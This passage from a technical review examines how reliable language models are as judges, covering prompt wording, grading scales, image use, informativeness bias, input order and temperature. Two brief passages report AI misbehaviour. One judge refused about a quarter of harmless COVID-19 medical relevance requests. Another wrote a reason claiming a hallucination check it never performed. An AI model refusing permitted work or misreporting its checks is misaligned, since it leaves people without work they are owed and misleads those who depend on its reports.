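New wording changes the text that the model reads, and this shifts the logits of the possible verdicts. In the magazine example, C had a logit of 2 and D had a logit of 1, a margin of 1 in favour of C. Let $m$ be the margin under the original wording and $b$ the amount by which the new wording shifts it. At temperature 0 the judge picks whichever letter has the higher logit, so its verdict changes when

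$$m \text{ and } m + b \text{ have opposite signs}$$

Suppose the new wording shifts the margin by 0.3 toward D. A margin of 1 falls to 0.7, and C still wins. A margin of 0.2 becomes −0.1, and D wins. At temperature 0, this small shift changes the verdict in the second case every time. At temperature 1, it lowers the probability of C only from 55% to 48%.

The share of verdicts that change depends on the test set as well as the judge. Rewording the instructions will change many verdicts on a set with many near-ties, but the same judge may look stable on a set where one answer in each pair is plainly wrong.

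Results on ratings fit this account. In the text-only study *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a new prompt with the same purpose changed about 30% of scores by one point. In one comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human score under both prompts or missed it under both on 439 of 495 items. On the other 56 (11%), it matched under only one prompt. The study's claim that its framework is highly robust to prompt variation refers to a system that predicts when a judge is reliable, not to the stability of individual scores.

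The study did not measure the judges' margins, so the explanation that small shifts push close verdicts across a boundary remains an inference. It also does not fully cover judges that write an analysis first, because new wording can change which details the analysis mentions, and this could reverse a verdict that was not close at the start.

### Tests on judges of images

The most direct evidence of how wording affects multimodal judges comes from *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026). The study measures inconsistency across prompts with a statistic called $C_V$, where 0.10 or less counts as consistent. On text tasks such as rating summaries and dialogue, $C_V$ was generally below 0.30 and sometimes below 0.10. On VIEScore tasks, in which the judge grades generated images, it ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, so none of the image results counted as consistent.

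Using a larger model made verdicts less sensitive to wording on text tasks but not on image tasks. The study concludes that vision-language evaluation is inherently more sensitive to wording. That may be right, but the image tasks also differed from the text tasks in subject and criteria. A fairer test would have judges grade the same kind of answer with and without an image.

Other multimodal studies offer weaker evidence. *OpenVAM* (2026) used a vision-language model to score written rationales against reference rationales, which a judge could do largely from the text. The study compared a default prompt with one that penalised invented objects and wrong locations more heavily and one that tolerated differences in phrasing. Scores agreed less across these prompts than across repeats of the default prompt, where the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.95. Some of the extra disagreement is legitimate,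 because the prompts gave different weights to the same faults.

Identical requests also produced somewhat different rankings. Kendall's tau between repeats was 0.79 to 0.82, so about one pair of items in ten changed order, ignoring ties.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge the visual evidence in models' reasoning, then replaced the judge's prompts with alternatives meant to preserve the task. The absolute scores changed, but the researchers' own model generally stayed in first place. This could happen if the new prompts shifted every model's score equally, but comparing scores from different prompts would still be misleading.

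Some studies never vary the prompt. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) uses one scoring template for all judges on the 2024 multimodal benchmark, with instructions to analyse the image before evaluating the response. Using the same wording makes the judges easier to compare, but it leaves open whether another reasonable template would have produced the same scores.

### The largest controlled test: JudgeSense

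JudgeSense measures the effect of wording more carefully, though only on text. Bellibatlu and colleagues drew its 880 items from four collections with human labels and ran 25 judges on them. The loss in the table is the drop in agreement caused by rewording, beyond the ordinary variation between repeat runs, so a loss of 0.05 means five extra changed verdicts per 100 items.

| Task | Items | Possible verdicts | Average loss | Judges in the average | Vendors | Clears the threshold of 0.02? |
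|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 250 | 1 to 5 | 0.181 | 19 | 6 | Yes |
| Decide whether a statement is factually correct | 250 | yes or no | 0.057 | 24 | 8 | Yes |
| Choose the better response | 130 | A or B | 0.045 | 20 | 7 | No |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 250 | A or B | 0.034 | 24 | 8 | No |

The averages leave out judges whose repeat agreement was below 0.90. All four averages exceed 0.02, the smallest loss that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider important in practice, but two are too uncertain to establish that the true loss is above 0.02.

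Seven of the 25 judges come from Alibaba's Qwen family, and models from one company share training data and methods. If they also share a weakness, their seven results may provide little more evidence than one. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore group the judges by vendor, which makes the margins of error about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. Without grouping, all four tasks would have cleared the threshold.

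The effect on preference falls just short of significance once corrected for testing four tasks. The paper describes its p-value of 0.042 as already corrected, but the mean and standard error give about the same value before any correction. The correction would double it to about 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05, which agrees with the paper's verdict that the effect is not established. A nonsignificant result isn't evidence that verdicts are stable. On relevance, 13 of the 24 judges had results too imprecise to detect an effect as small as the one measured.

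The losses varied widely between judges. On coherence, Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.332, compared with 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Model size did not reliably predict the loss. In the Qwen 3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 0.004 on relevance, while the 32-billion-parameter one lost 0.036. The set of judges includes no OpenAI models, and every judge except Claude Opus 4.7 ran at temperature 0.

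The current benchmark replaces a version that its creators withdrew after review. The old version put the correct candidate first in every pair and had only 75 items, which the developers had typed into the code but described as drawn from established benchmarks. One of its factuality instructions asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant that the response was accurate, while the other wordings used "yes" for that. A judge that answered both versions correctly therefore appeared to contradict itself. The flip rate was nearly the same for every judge, which pointed to a fault in the benchmark.

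The new version still assumes that its paired instructions mean the same thing. An automated check confirms that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers and that neither reverses the question, but Bellibatlu and colleagues did not have independent readers compare the 40 pairs. A judge might apply a slightly different standard when the instruction says "accurate" than when it says "factually correct", and the benchmark would then count a difference in meaning as instability.

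The relevance task has a clearer flaw, because three of its five instructions ask for only a letter, for example with "A or B only", while the other two are less strict about the answer's format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers to 32.7% of requests on one side of the comparison and 12.2% on the other. It also refused 24.7% of the relevance requests, which concern medical research on COVID-19. Much of its apparent sensitivity to wording therefore came from differences in how often it gave a usable verdict. Its repeat agreement was only 0.789, so the average excludes this result.

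### Why ratings move more than choices

The coherence task lost three times as much agreement as the factuality task, and much of the difference comes from the number of possible answers. Suppose a judge forms an estimate of each summary's quality, and these estimates spread evenly over a range of width $W$. The judge then reports which of $k$ equal bands contains the estimate. If new wording shifts every estimate by a small amount $\delta$, the reported verdict changes only for estimates within $\delta$ of a boundary. There are $k - 1$ boundaries, so

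$$\text{share of verdicts that change} = \frac{(k-1)\,\delta}{W}$$

Because a five-point scale has four boundaries between grades and a yes-or-no question has one, the same shift would change ratings four times as often as yes-or-no answers. Merging the five grades into two should remove 75% of the changes.

Bellibatlu and colleagues did that merger, counting ratings of 4 and 5 as high and 1 to 3 as low, and recalculated the losses. The average fell from 0.181 to 0.074, a reduction of 59%. This is less than 75%, possibly because many summaries lie near the boundary between 3 and 4, where a change in rating can still move a summary between low and high. Splitting the scale at another point would give a different figure.

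After the merger, coherence still lost about 1.3 times as much as factuality, so coherence ratings may be slightly more sensitive to wording. Most rating changes were small. The median judge gave the same rating under both wordings 76% of the time, and the median quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises one-point changes only lightly, was 0.82.

These results are a weak argument for preferring choices to ratings. A judge may become less confident in a "yes" without changing its answer, so a two-way question can hide a shift that a rating would reveal. The loss of 0.034 on relevance may reflect stable judgment or a measure too coarse to detect the instability. If the ranking depends only on the winner of each pair, the hidden shift is harmless until it changes an answer. Users who rely on the scores themselves need to know about the shift before then.

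### The grading scale as part of the instruction

If changing "1 to 5" to "1 to 10" in the instructions only changed the units, dividing each score by the scale's maximum would make the results match. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* with six text-only judges, which scored 5,497 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The judges could use fractions on every scale, so even the shortest scale allowed fine distinctions.

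Li and colleagues converted all scores to a range of 0 to 1 and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). For $n$ items scored on $k$ scales, the coefficient is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V - E}{V + (k-1)E + k(S - E)/n}$$

$V$ measures how much the items differ in their average score, $S$ measures how much the average score differs between scales, and $E$ measures the remaining variation. An ICC of 1 means identical scores. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC falls when one set of scores is uniformly higher. If three answers receive 1, 2 and 3 in one set and 2, 3 and 4 in another, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the ICC is 0.67.

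Agreement between scales was high where the question had a fairly definite answer, averaging 0.949 for detecting toxic text and 0.958 for moral choices. It averaged 0.740 on the open-ended questions in MT-Bench, ranging from 0.479 for Mistral 7B to 0.868 for Llama 3.3 70B. Because the judges ran at temperature 1 and there is no baseline from repeated runs on one scale, it is unclear how much of the disagreement on MT-Bench came from changing the scale and how much from random variation.

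To find which scale brought the judges' scores closest to people's, Li and colleagues also had twelve graduate students score 150 of the items on all three scales. The ICC between the average human score and the average judge score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. They therefore recommend 0–5 as the best overall choice and call 0–10 consistently the weakest.

The evidence for a general ranking of scales is weak, because the gap between 0–5 and 0–100 is small and 0–10 gave the best agreement on MT-Bench. Less consistent human scores may also explain part of the weakness of 0–10. Agreement among the six male raters fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the six female raters hardly changed. The judges' agreement with the men fell by 0.088, compared with 0.026 for the women. Less consistent human scores would lower the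 measured agreement even if the judges were equally good on both scales.

The study gives good reason not to convert scores between scales. A judge that gives a candidate 4 out of 5 might not give it 8 out of 10, so candidates being compared should all be scored on the same scale.

### Multimodal models that answer questions

There is far more evidence on how wording affects multimodal models' answers to questions than on how it affects their verdicts as judges. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested 10 multimodal models on multiple-choice questions about images and videos, using 61 types of prompt in 15 categories. The prompts varied in option labels, layout, grammar, length, the reasoning requested and the role assigned to the model. Minor changes in phrasing and structure shifted accuracy by up to 15% for certain models and prompts.

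Random variation between runs was much smaller than the effect of rewording the prompt. Over three runs on one of the image benchmarks, the accuracy of the open models had a standard deviation below 0.3 percentage points. GPT-4o answered 53.5% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly with the simplest prompt and averaged 57.8% across the range of prompts, excluding the highest and lowest tenth of results.

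No single wording was best for every model, because the same edit often helped one group of models and hurt another. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better when the instructions let them reason, while step-by-step prompts did not help the open models. Poor grammar in the instructions lowered the accuracy of the open models but not of the two proprietary ones.

Many of the 61 prompts do more than rephrase the request. One includes an instruction to act as a careless student who overlooks visual details, and it cut the proprietary models' accuracy by about half. Following that instruction means making mistakes, so the drop mostly shows that the models complied. Another prompt includes the hint that option A has a 25% chance of being correct. This adds no information when there are four options, but hints of this kind tended to lower the open models' accuracy.

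These findings make it likely that wording also affects multimodal judges, because picking option B in a test and picking candidate B in a comparison both require the model to read an image and produce a letter. They don't show how large the effect is, because the models in the study are all from 2024 and the study measured accuracy rather than how often a model gives the same answer after rewording. A model could answer 60% of questions correctly under each of two wordings but get different questions right each time.

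### Is the sensitivity an artifact of grading?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that studies of prompt sensitivity often blame the model for a failure of the grading software. Suppose the correct option is B and the model writes "the second option". A program that searches for the letter B marks this wrong. If a reworded prompt then gets the model to write "B", the model appears to have improved, although its answer was right both times.

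They tested seven text models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the usual method ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities it assigns to the options. Under this method, the accuracy of Gemma 2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When Gemini 2.0 Flash read the written answers and compared them with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. (The paper also reports a range of 0.17 for these results, but 12 values with so small a standard deviation can't differ by more than about 0.02. The figure is probably a misprint for 0.017.)

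The rankings of the tested models also became steadier. For four open models, the average rank correlation between templates on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, the correlation was already 0.96 with ordinary software, which could match equivalent expressions. This supports the explanation that rigid matching had made the rankings unstable.

The objection is strong against studies that use rigid matching, but some sensitivity remained. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators also checked the answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right with some templates and wrong with others. Hua and colleagues describe the variation as minimal, which is fair for average accuracy but less so for individual answers.

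Misread answers also don't easily explain the results in *Promptception*. Ismithdeen and colleagues compared their software's reading of the answers with a human reading for two models on one benchmark. The two readings matched at least 99.3% of the time, so misreadings can't account for shifts of several percentage points in those tests.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that a model used as a grader may itself be sensitive to wording. Hua and colleagues changed the prompts for the models that answered the questions, but they kept the grader's instructions essentially fixed and report no test of rewording them. When they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the results stayed almost the same.

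The two sets of results are compatible because the graders did different tasks. The grader in *Flaw or Artifact?* was given the correct answer and only had to check whether a response matched it, and few of those decisions are close. The judges in JudgeSense had no reference answer, and a multimodal judge that compares two descriptions of a photograph usually has none either.

Bellibatlu and colleagues are less convincing when they reply that their strict reading of verdicts protects JudgeSense from the objection, because strict reading is what Hua and colleagues criticise. JudgeSense counts an unreadable verdict as a disagreement. This could inflate the losses on relevance, where about 9% of Gemma 4 31B's answers were unreadable. It can't explain the loss on coherence, because no judge gave more than 0.8% unreadable answers on that task.

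### The system prompt on its own

No published study appears to have varied only the system prompt of a multimodal judge. The image tests in the item response theory study vary the judge's prompt but don't test the system prompt separately. *Promptception* includes role descriptions, which are typical of system prompts, but mostly places its instructions after the question and options. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* labels the opening sentence of its prompt "system role" and never changes it.

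A proper test of sensitivity to the system prompt's wording would replace the prompt with paraphrases while keeping the images, candidates and user message fixed. Each version would be run several times to measure how much verdicts vary when the prompt stays the same. A separate comparison could test whether placement matters by moving one sentence, such as a warning about position bias, verbatim from the system prompt to the user message.

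## Whether the judge uses the image, and what instructions can do about it

A judge comparing two descriptions of a photograph needs the image to tell which is accurate, because a false description can be as fluent, long and detailed as a true one. The judge can still rank the descriptions from the text alone, and if it ranks them by length or amount of detail, its rankings will look perfectly consistent. Instructions can ask the judge to check the answers against the image, but they don't guarantee that it will.

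### A wrong colour in rich detail

In a hypothetical example, a photograph shows a green bicycle against a brick wall, and a user asks what is in the picture. A short answer is "A green bicycle leans against a wall." A detailed answer is "A red bicycle with a leather saddle and a wicker basket leans against a brick wall." The detailed answer is correct except for the colour.

The detailed answer will probably win under the instruction "prefer the more helpful answer", because it makes six claims (the bicycle, its colour, the saddle, the basket, the wall and the brick) and the short answer makes three. A judge can count the claims without looking at the photograph.

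Under "first check each claim against the image", a judge that complies finds three true claims in the short answer, and five true claims and one false one in the detailed answer. But the instruction doesn't specify how much a false claim should cost. If a true claim earns one point and a false claim costs $w$ points, the scores are

$$\text{short} = 3, \qquad \text{detailed} = 5 - w$$

The short answer wins only if $w$ is greater than 2. A judge could therefore check every claim correctly and still prefer the answer with the wrong colour. To prevent this, the instructions would need another rule, for example that an answer that contradicts the image loses to one that doesn't.

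The check can also fail. Park and colleagues distinguish a judge that misreads the image from one that reads it correctly but still accepts a response that contradicts it. To test this, they altered responses from the 2024 benchmark. Judges reliably rejected responses with errors in both the image description and the reasoning, but their accuracy dropped substantially when only the description was wrong and the reasoning stayed plausible.

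*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* reports a real case that closely resembles the bicycle example. The photograph shows a cat on a black laptop. One answer describes the scene correctly without naming the laptop's colour, and the other adds more detail but calls the laptop silver. The judge, Phi-4-Multimodal, preferred the second answer and listed the silver colour among the details missing from the first. When the same model described the photograph, it called the laptop black.

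### Judging with the image removed

That study also tested judges on pairs of answers with the image removed. GPT-4o's agreement with human verdicts fell only from 66.5% to 65.5% on the 2024 benchmark and from 61.1% to 57.9% on VL-RewardBench. Across six judges, the image added at most 2.9 percentage points on the 2024 benchmark and 4.0 on VL-RewardBench. Two of the six judges did slightly better without the image on the 2024 benchmark.

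These figures don't establish the researchers' conclusion that judges are nearly blind to images, because an image might change many verdicts, some for the better and some for the worse, and leave overall accuracy almost the same.

In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) observed that pattern in a labelling task. Thirteen judges decided how figurative a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" was in each of 200 sentences. They were instructed to use only the sentence and ignore any image. Adding an image that matched the meaning in the sentence still changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Agreement with human labels barely changed, from 54.4% with no image to 53.7% with a matching image and 54.7% with a misleading one.

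Omar and colleagues conclude that the presence of an image matters, not what it shows. Their main evidence is that only 37% of the differences in labels between the two images followed the meaning in the picture. But swapping one image for the other changed 17.1% of labels, almost as many as adding an image did. The content must therefore have some effect, unless much of that 17.1% is ordinary variation between runs. Their control kept the image fixed and deleted the instruction to ignore it, which changed 11.6% of labels. Because this changes the prompt, it doesn't measure variation between runs.

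### Informativeness bias

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* attributes many wrong verdicts to informativeness bias, a preference for the answer that offers more explanation, facts or context even when the image contradicts it. To measure the bias, the researchers had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without showing it the image. People agreed with GPT-4o's choice on 91 of 100 pairs sampled from the 2024 benchmark and 94 of 100 from VL-RewardBench.

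They then divided the pairs into those where people preferred the more informative answer and those where people preferred the less informative one:

$$\text{informativeness bias} = \text{accuracy when detail helps} - \text{accuracy when detail misleads}$$

On the 2024 benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second, a bias of 59 percentage points. The bias was 41 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30 for Phi-4-Multimodal.

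The overall accuracy doesn't show this because people prefer the less informative answer in only 32% of the pairs. A rule that always picked the more informative answer would agree with people 68% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o (66.5%) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (67.6%). If the two kinds of pair were equally common, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 56%, not far above guessing.

A judge that can't make out the image could show a large bias even if it doesn't favor detail over truth, because choosing the more informative answer would match people's preference in about two pairs out of three. The researchers reply that judges often answer the question correctly when asked directly, then choose an answer that contradicts their own. They support this with individual examples, so it is unclear how much of the bias this explains.

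Removing the image increased the bias by as much as 18.6 points, so the judges do use the image to discount misleading detail, though not enough.

Longer answers tend to be more informative, but length explains only part of the bias. The researchers had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair without adding information, then kept the pairs whose lengths differed by at most five words. On those pairs, GPT-4o's bias fell from 59 to 45 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 41 to 34. Telling a judge to ignore length would therefore leave most of the bias in place.

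The usual instructions may even encourage the bias. They often list accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail as criteria, and only accuracy requires the image.

The measured bias also depends on the human labels, some of which the researchers corrected before running the tests. In one published example, they changed the preferred answer from a long one to a single sentence. Corrections like this add pairs in which favoring the more detailed answer is a mistake, which could make the measured bias larger.

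### BIRCH: correcting the answers before comparing them

The same researchers propose a prompting method called BIRCH, which requires no training. It works in three steps:

1. The judge compares each answer with the image, corrects mistakes and removes unsupported claims, with a comment explaining each removal.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into one text, called the anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks a winner.

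One request covers the first two steps and a second covers the third. In the bicycle example, the judge should change "red" to "green" in the first step and keep the saddle and basket. The anchor would then describe a green bicycle with a leather saddle and a wicker basket against a brick wall. In the third step, the wrong colour appears as a conflict between two texts, which the judge may notice more easily than a conflict between a text and a picture.

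Building the anchor from the candidates matters. In a simpler version, the judge answers the question first and uses its own answer as the reference. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.3% to 31.8% when detail misled, but lowered it from 85.3% to 80.7% when detail helped, because the judge started rejecting true details that its own answer omitted. Overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Having the judge caption the image first didn't help GPT-4o either.

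BIRCH improved accuracy on both groups of pairs. These are the results on the 2024 benchmark:

| Judge | When detail misleads | When detail helps | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% → 45.3% | 85.3% → 90.1% | 66.5% → 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.3% → 52.0% | 79.9% → 83.4% | 66.9% → 73.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 29.3% → 50.7% | 82.2% → 86.6% | 65.3% → 75.1% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 39.1% → 44.4% | 68.6% → 71.9% | 59.2% → 63.1% |

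Across eight judges and both benchmarks, the overall gains ranged from 2.6 to 9.8 points. The extra request roughly doubled the time per pair for the one judge timed, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o did worse than chance on the pairs where detail misled, choosing wrongly in more than half of them. The researchers describe two kinds of failure. In one case, an answer gave 5.2 million instead of 5,200 million, and the judge copied the error into the anchor. Such errors are especially harmful because the final prompt describes the anchor as reliable and accurate. In the other case, the anchor was sound, but the judge still chose the more informative answer.

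### Changing one input at a time

*MM-JudgeBias* tests directly whether a judge responds to each part of its input. The judge scores one response from 1 to 10, then scores the same response again after the researchers alter the question, the image or both. Five of the nine alterations remove or contradict something the judge needs, so the score should fall. The other four leave the quality of the response unchanged, so the score should stay the same.

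Let $y$ be the first score and $\hat{y}$ the second. For alterations that should lower the score, the measure is the share of the possible loss that the judge imposed:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1}$$

For the others, it is

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{\max(y - 1,\, 10 - y)}$$

A fall from 9 to 7 gives a sensitivity of 0.25 or a stability of 0.75. Both measures are averages over many items, and 1 is the best possible result. The benchmark's 1,804 items cover subjects such as charts, documents, mathematics and everyday scenes. The table shows the average result over 26 models.

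| Alteration | The score should | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| A black image replaces the real one | fall | 0.29 |
| The question disappears | fall | 0.32 |
| The question disappears and the image is black | fall | 0.55 |
| An unrelated question replaces the real one | fall | 0.98 |
| An unrelated image replaces the real one | fall | 0.52 |
| A detailed caption follows the question | stay the same | 0.86 |
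| An unrelated image accompanies a text-only question | stay the same | 0.91 |
| The image looks different but shows the same content | stay the same | 0.84 |
| Words related to the question appear on the image | stay the same | 0.87 |

Judges almost always noticed an unrelated question, which they could detect from the text alone, but they were much worse at noticing an unrelated image. With a black image, responses lost only 29% of the points they could have lost. This figure varied widely between judges. It was 91% for Gemini 3 Pro, 68% for Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning turned on, 19% for GPT-5.1 and 5% for GPT-4.1 mini.

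The stability results look better than they are. For a first score of 9, a stability of 0.84 corresponds to an average change of about 1.3 points on the ten-point scale. A change that size can reorder answers of similar quality, even though the image's content is the same.

Some low sensitivity to missing input may be reasonable. If a response says that the car on the left is a Volkswagen, a judge can infer the missing question and has little reason to deduct many points. A black image is a fairer test of whether the judge uses the image, but it forces the judge to give a score when it might otherwise give none. When three judges were allowed to answer "N/A", they did so on 6.5% to 26.1% of items. They still scored the rest, and their overall results fell only slightly.

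*MM-JudgeBias* scores each response separately, so its results don't show how often a comparison of two answers would change. If two answers each keep an undeserved 8, the judge could still rank them correctly by comparing them on other grounds.

### What an instruction to check can achieve

The same benchmark directly tests the effect of instructions. One version of the prompt told three judges to verify the question, the image and the response. Another told them to break the criteria into parts, inspect each input separately and then combine the findings. The table gives the average over all nine alterations.

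| Judge | Original prompt | Told to verify every input | Given a procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.612 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.653 |

Both prompts modestly helped the two general-purpose models. LLaVA-Critic, a model trained for judging, did worse when told to verify every input and about the same when given the procedure. Such instructions therefore need to be tested on the judge that will receive them.

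The results for pair comparisons are similar. *MJ1* (2026) compares an open-ended prompt with one that takes the judge through a fixed sequence of checks against the images. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the fixed sequence raised accuracy by 3.8 points for image editing and 1.7 points for multimodal reasoning, without any training.

A judge may also miss an error that its instructions warn against. In one case from Laskar and colleagues, whose prompt warns against hallucinations, an answer describes a bench with an inscription that isn't there. When the question and answers were in English, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite identified the inscription as invented and rejected the answer. When they were in French, it chose the same answer and praised it for correctly identifying the inscription. A judge's written reason can therefore describe a successful check when the check failed or never took place.

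### The order of images and text

A judge that uses the image may still be sensitive to where the image comes in the request. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested 18 multimodal models on questions with shuffled inputs. The models were answering questions rather than judging, but a judge also receives several items in some order, which may include images.

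Each question appeared in six orders. Paruchuri and colleagues counted a flip whenever the six answers weren't all the same, so their rates are higher than the flip rate based on majority verdicts and aren't comparable with it.

| What they reordered | Average of 18 models | Gemini Pro 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36% | 11% |
| Passages of evidence | 41% | 13% |
| Ranked documents | 26% | 8% |
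| Images in a set | 24% | 10% |
| Text and images mixed together | 50% | 25% |

Gemini Pro 3.1 was the most stable model, with an average flip rate of 13.4%. The highest rates came from mixed text and images, but those rates include some error because another model decided whether the answers were equivalent. For sets of images, the researchers excluded questions that refer to an image by its position, such as "the second picture", because reordering the images can change the correct answer. This removed 52 of the 70 questions in one dataset. Shuffling images for a judge requires the same precaution.

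Some flips would have occurred without reordering. To estimate how many, Paruchuri and colleagues gave two Gemini models each question six times in the same order at temperature 0, then subtracted that flip rate from the rate with reordering. On a set of medical questions with several images, Gemini Pro 3.1 flipped on 3% of questions in a fixed order and 10% with reordering. For Gemini Flash 3, the rates were 10% and 14%.

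This difference shrank at higher temperatures. With reordered answer options, it fell from 5.2 percentage points at temperature 0 to an average of 1.7 at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0 for Gemini Pro, and from 4.9 to 2.2 for Gemini Flash. Random variation hides the effect of order here, much as it hid the effect of wording for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the agent harness. When many answers already change with the options in a fixed order, reordering can add few new flips. The smaller difference therefore doesn't show that order has almost no effect on the models at higher temperatures.

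Paruchuri and colleagues therefore also measured how much accuracy varied between orders after correcting for random variation. At higher temperatures, the comparison of flip rates barely detected the effect of reordering the options, but the variation in accuracy fell much less, from 13.4 to 10.2 points for Gemini Pro and from 17.3 to 14.1 for Gemini Flash. Order still had most of its effect on accuracy.

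Prompts did little to make the models robust to the order of visual material. In one test, Gemini Pro rewrote the evidence in a standard form before answering. This cut flips from 30% to 18% on a set of text-based medical questions but left them at 29% on mathematics problems with images. A short disclaimer about order, tested on five models, increased flips by an average of 2 percentage points.

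## How the judge's own temperature changes its verdicts

A higher temperature makes a judge depart more often from its most likely verdict. It can also change which verdict is most likely, but only if the judge writes an analysis first or if software works out the winner from separate scores. Nearly all the evidence comes from text-only judges, and only one of the studies below, from 2024, varied the temperature of a judge that saw images.

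### A verdict written at once

Suppose the instructions ask for a single letter, and the judge's logit for A is 0.5 higher than its logit for B. With only two letters in contention, the softmax formula depends only on the temperature and this gap, $g$:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

The judge picks A over B 54% of the time at a temperature of 3, 62% at 1 and 92% at 0.2. A remains the more likely winner at every temperature, because dividing both logits by the same positive number can't reverse their order.

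Suppose rewording the instructions moves the gap to −0.3, making B the more likely verdict. The table shows how often A wins under each wording, and how often two runs agree when they use the same wording (averaged over the two wordings) and when they use different ones.

| Judge temperature | A wins, original wording | A wins, new wording | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, different wordings |
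|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 43% | 52% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 18% | 78% | 23% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At temperatures near zero, the judge gives the same verdict every time it sees the same wording, but the two wordings always lead to opposite verdicts. A team that tried only one wording would see identical verdicts on every run and have no sign that the other wording would reverse the result.

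This happens only on pairs where the new wording changes the judge's favourite. If most pairs keep the same favourite, a low temperature will usually also raise agreement between wordings over the whole test set. But the remaining disagreements recur on every run, so repeating the request with the same wording doesn't reveal them.

### An analysis before the verdict

Take the photograph of the green bicycle again. Answer A is the detailed description that calls the bicycle red, and answer B is the short, accurate one. Suppose the judge's analysis can open in three ways, and the opening settles the verdict:

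| Opening of the analysis | Logit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A describes the scene in more detail | 1.0 | A |
| The bicycle in the photograph is green | 0.8 | B |
| A gets the colour wrong | 0.8 | B |

Under greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring option, the judge opens with the remark about detail and picks A every time. At temperature 1, that opening has a weight of $e^{1.0} = 2.72$, and the other two have weights of $e^{0.8} = 2.23$ each. Each of those two is less likely than the remark about detail, but both lead to B, so B wins with a probability of 4.45/7.17, or 62%.

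At any temperature,

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-0.2/T}}$$

The probability that the judge picks A equals one half at $T = 0.2/\ln 2$, or about 0.29. The judge usually picks A below that temperature and B above it. Two teams could therefore give the same judge the same instructions and answers, repeat the request hundreds of times, and still report different winners if one ran the judge at 0.2 and the other at 1.

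The higher temperature happens to favour the accurate answer here. If two openings praised the detail and only one mentioned the colour, the higher temperature would favour the wrong answer, so the example isn't an argument for high temperatures. Real analyses also branch at many points. Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, so it may not produce the most likely analysis overall.

In *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) infer from the formula for a verdict given without prior reasoning that temperature should mainly affect how reproducible verdicts are, without shifting average accuracy much. They also note that reasoning first can lead to a completely different output, a case the formula doesn't cover.

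### A winner worked out from two scores

Even when the judge does no reasoning, temperature can change the usual result if the judge scores each answer separately and software compares the scores. For example, if the judge gives answer A either 8 or 9 (with logits of 1 and 0) and answer B either 8 or 7 (also with logits of 1 and 0), the answers tie about 53% of the time at temperature 1, but A wins about 61% of the time at temperature 2.

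At temperature 0, the judge always gives answers A and B a score of 8 each, so they tie every time. At temperature 1, each answer gets 8 in 73% of runs, so they tie 53% of the time and A wins the other 47%. At temperature 2, A wins 61% of the time and they tie the other 39%.

In this case, sampling at temperature 1 reveals a real difference between A and B. The judge leans toward a higher score for A and a lower one for B, but at temperature 0 the software receives only the top choice for each. However, any single run at temperature 1 is about equally likely to produce a tie or a win.

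### Early tests with GPT-4

The test on images comes from *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Huang and Wei, 2024). They had GPT-4 Vision, a model long since superseded, label a dataset of generated images called VisionPrefer. The judge scored four images for each text prompt on faithfulness to the prompt, attractiveness, freedom from distortion and harmlessness. Wu and colleagues converted the scores into 1.2 million preferences between pairs of images and used them to train other models.

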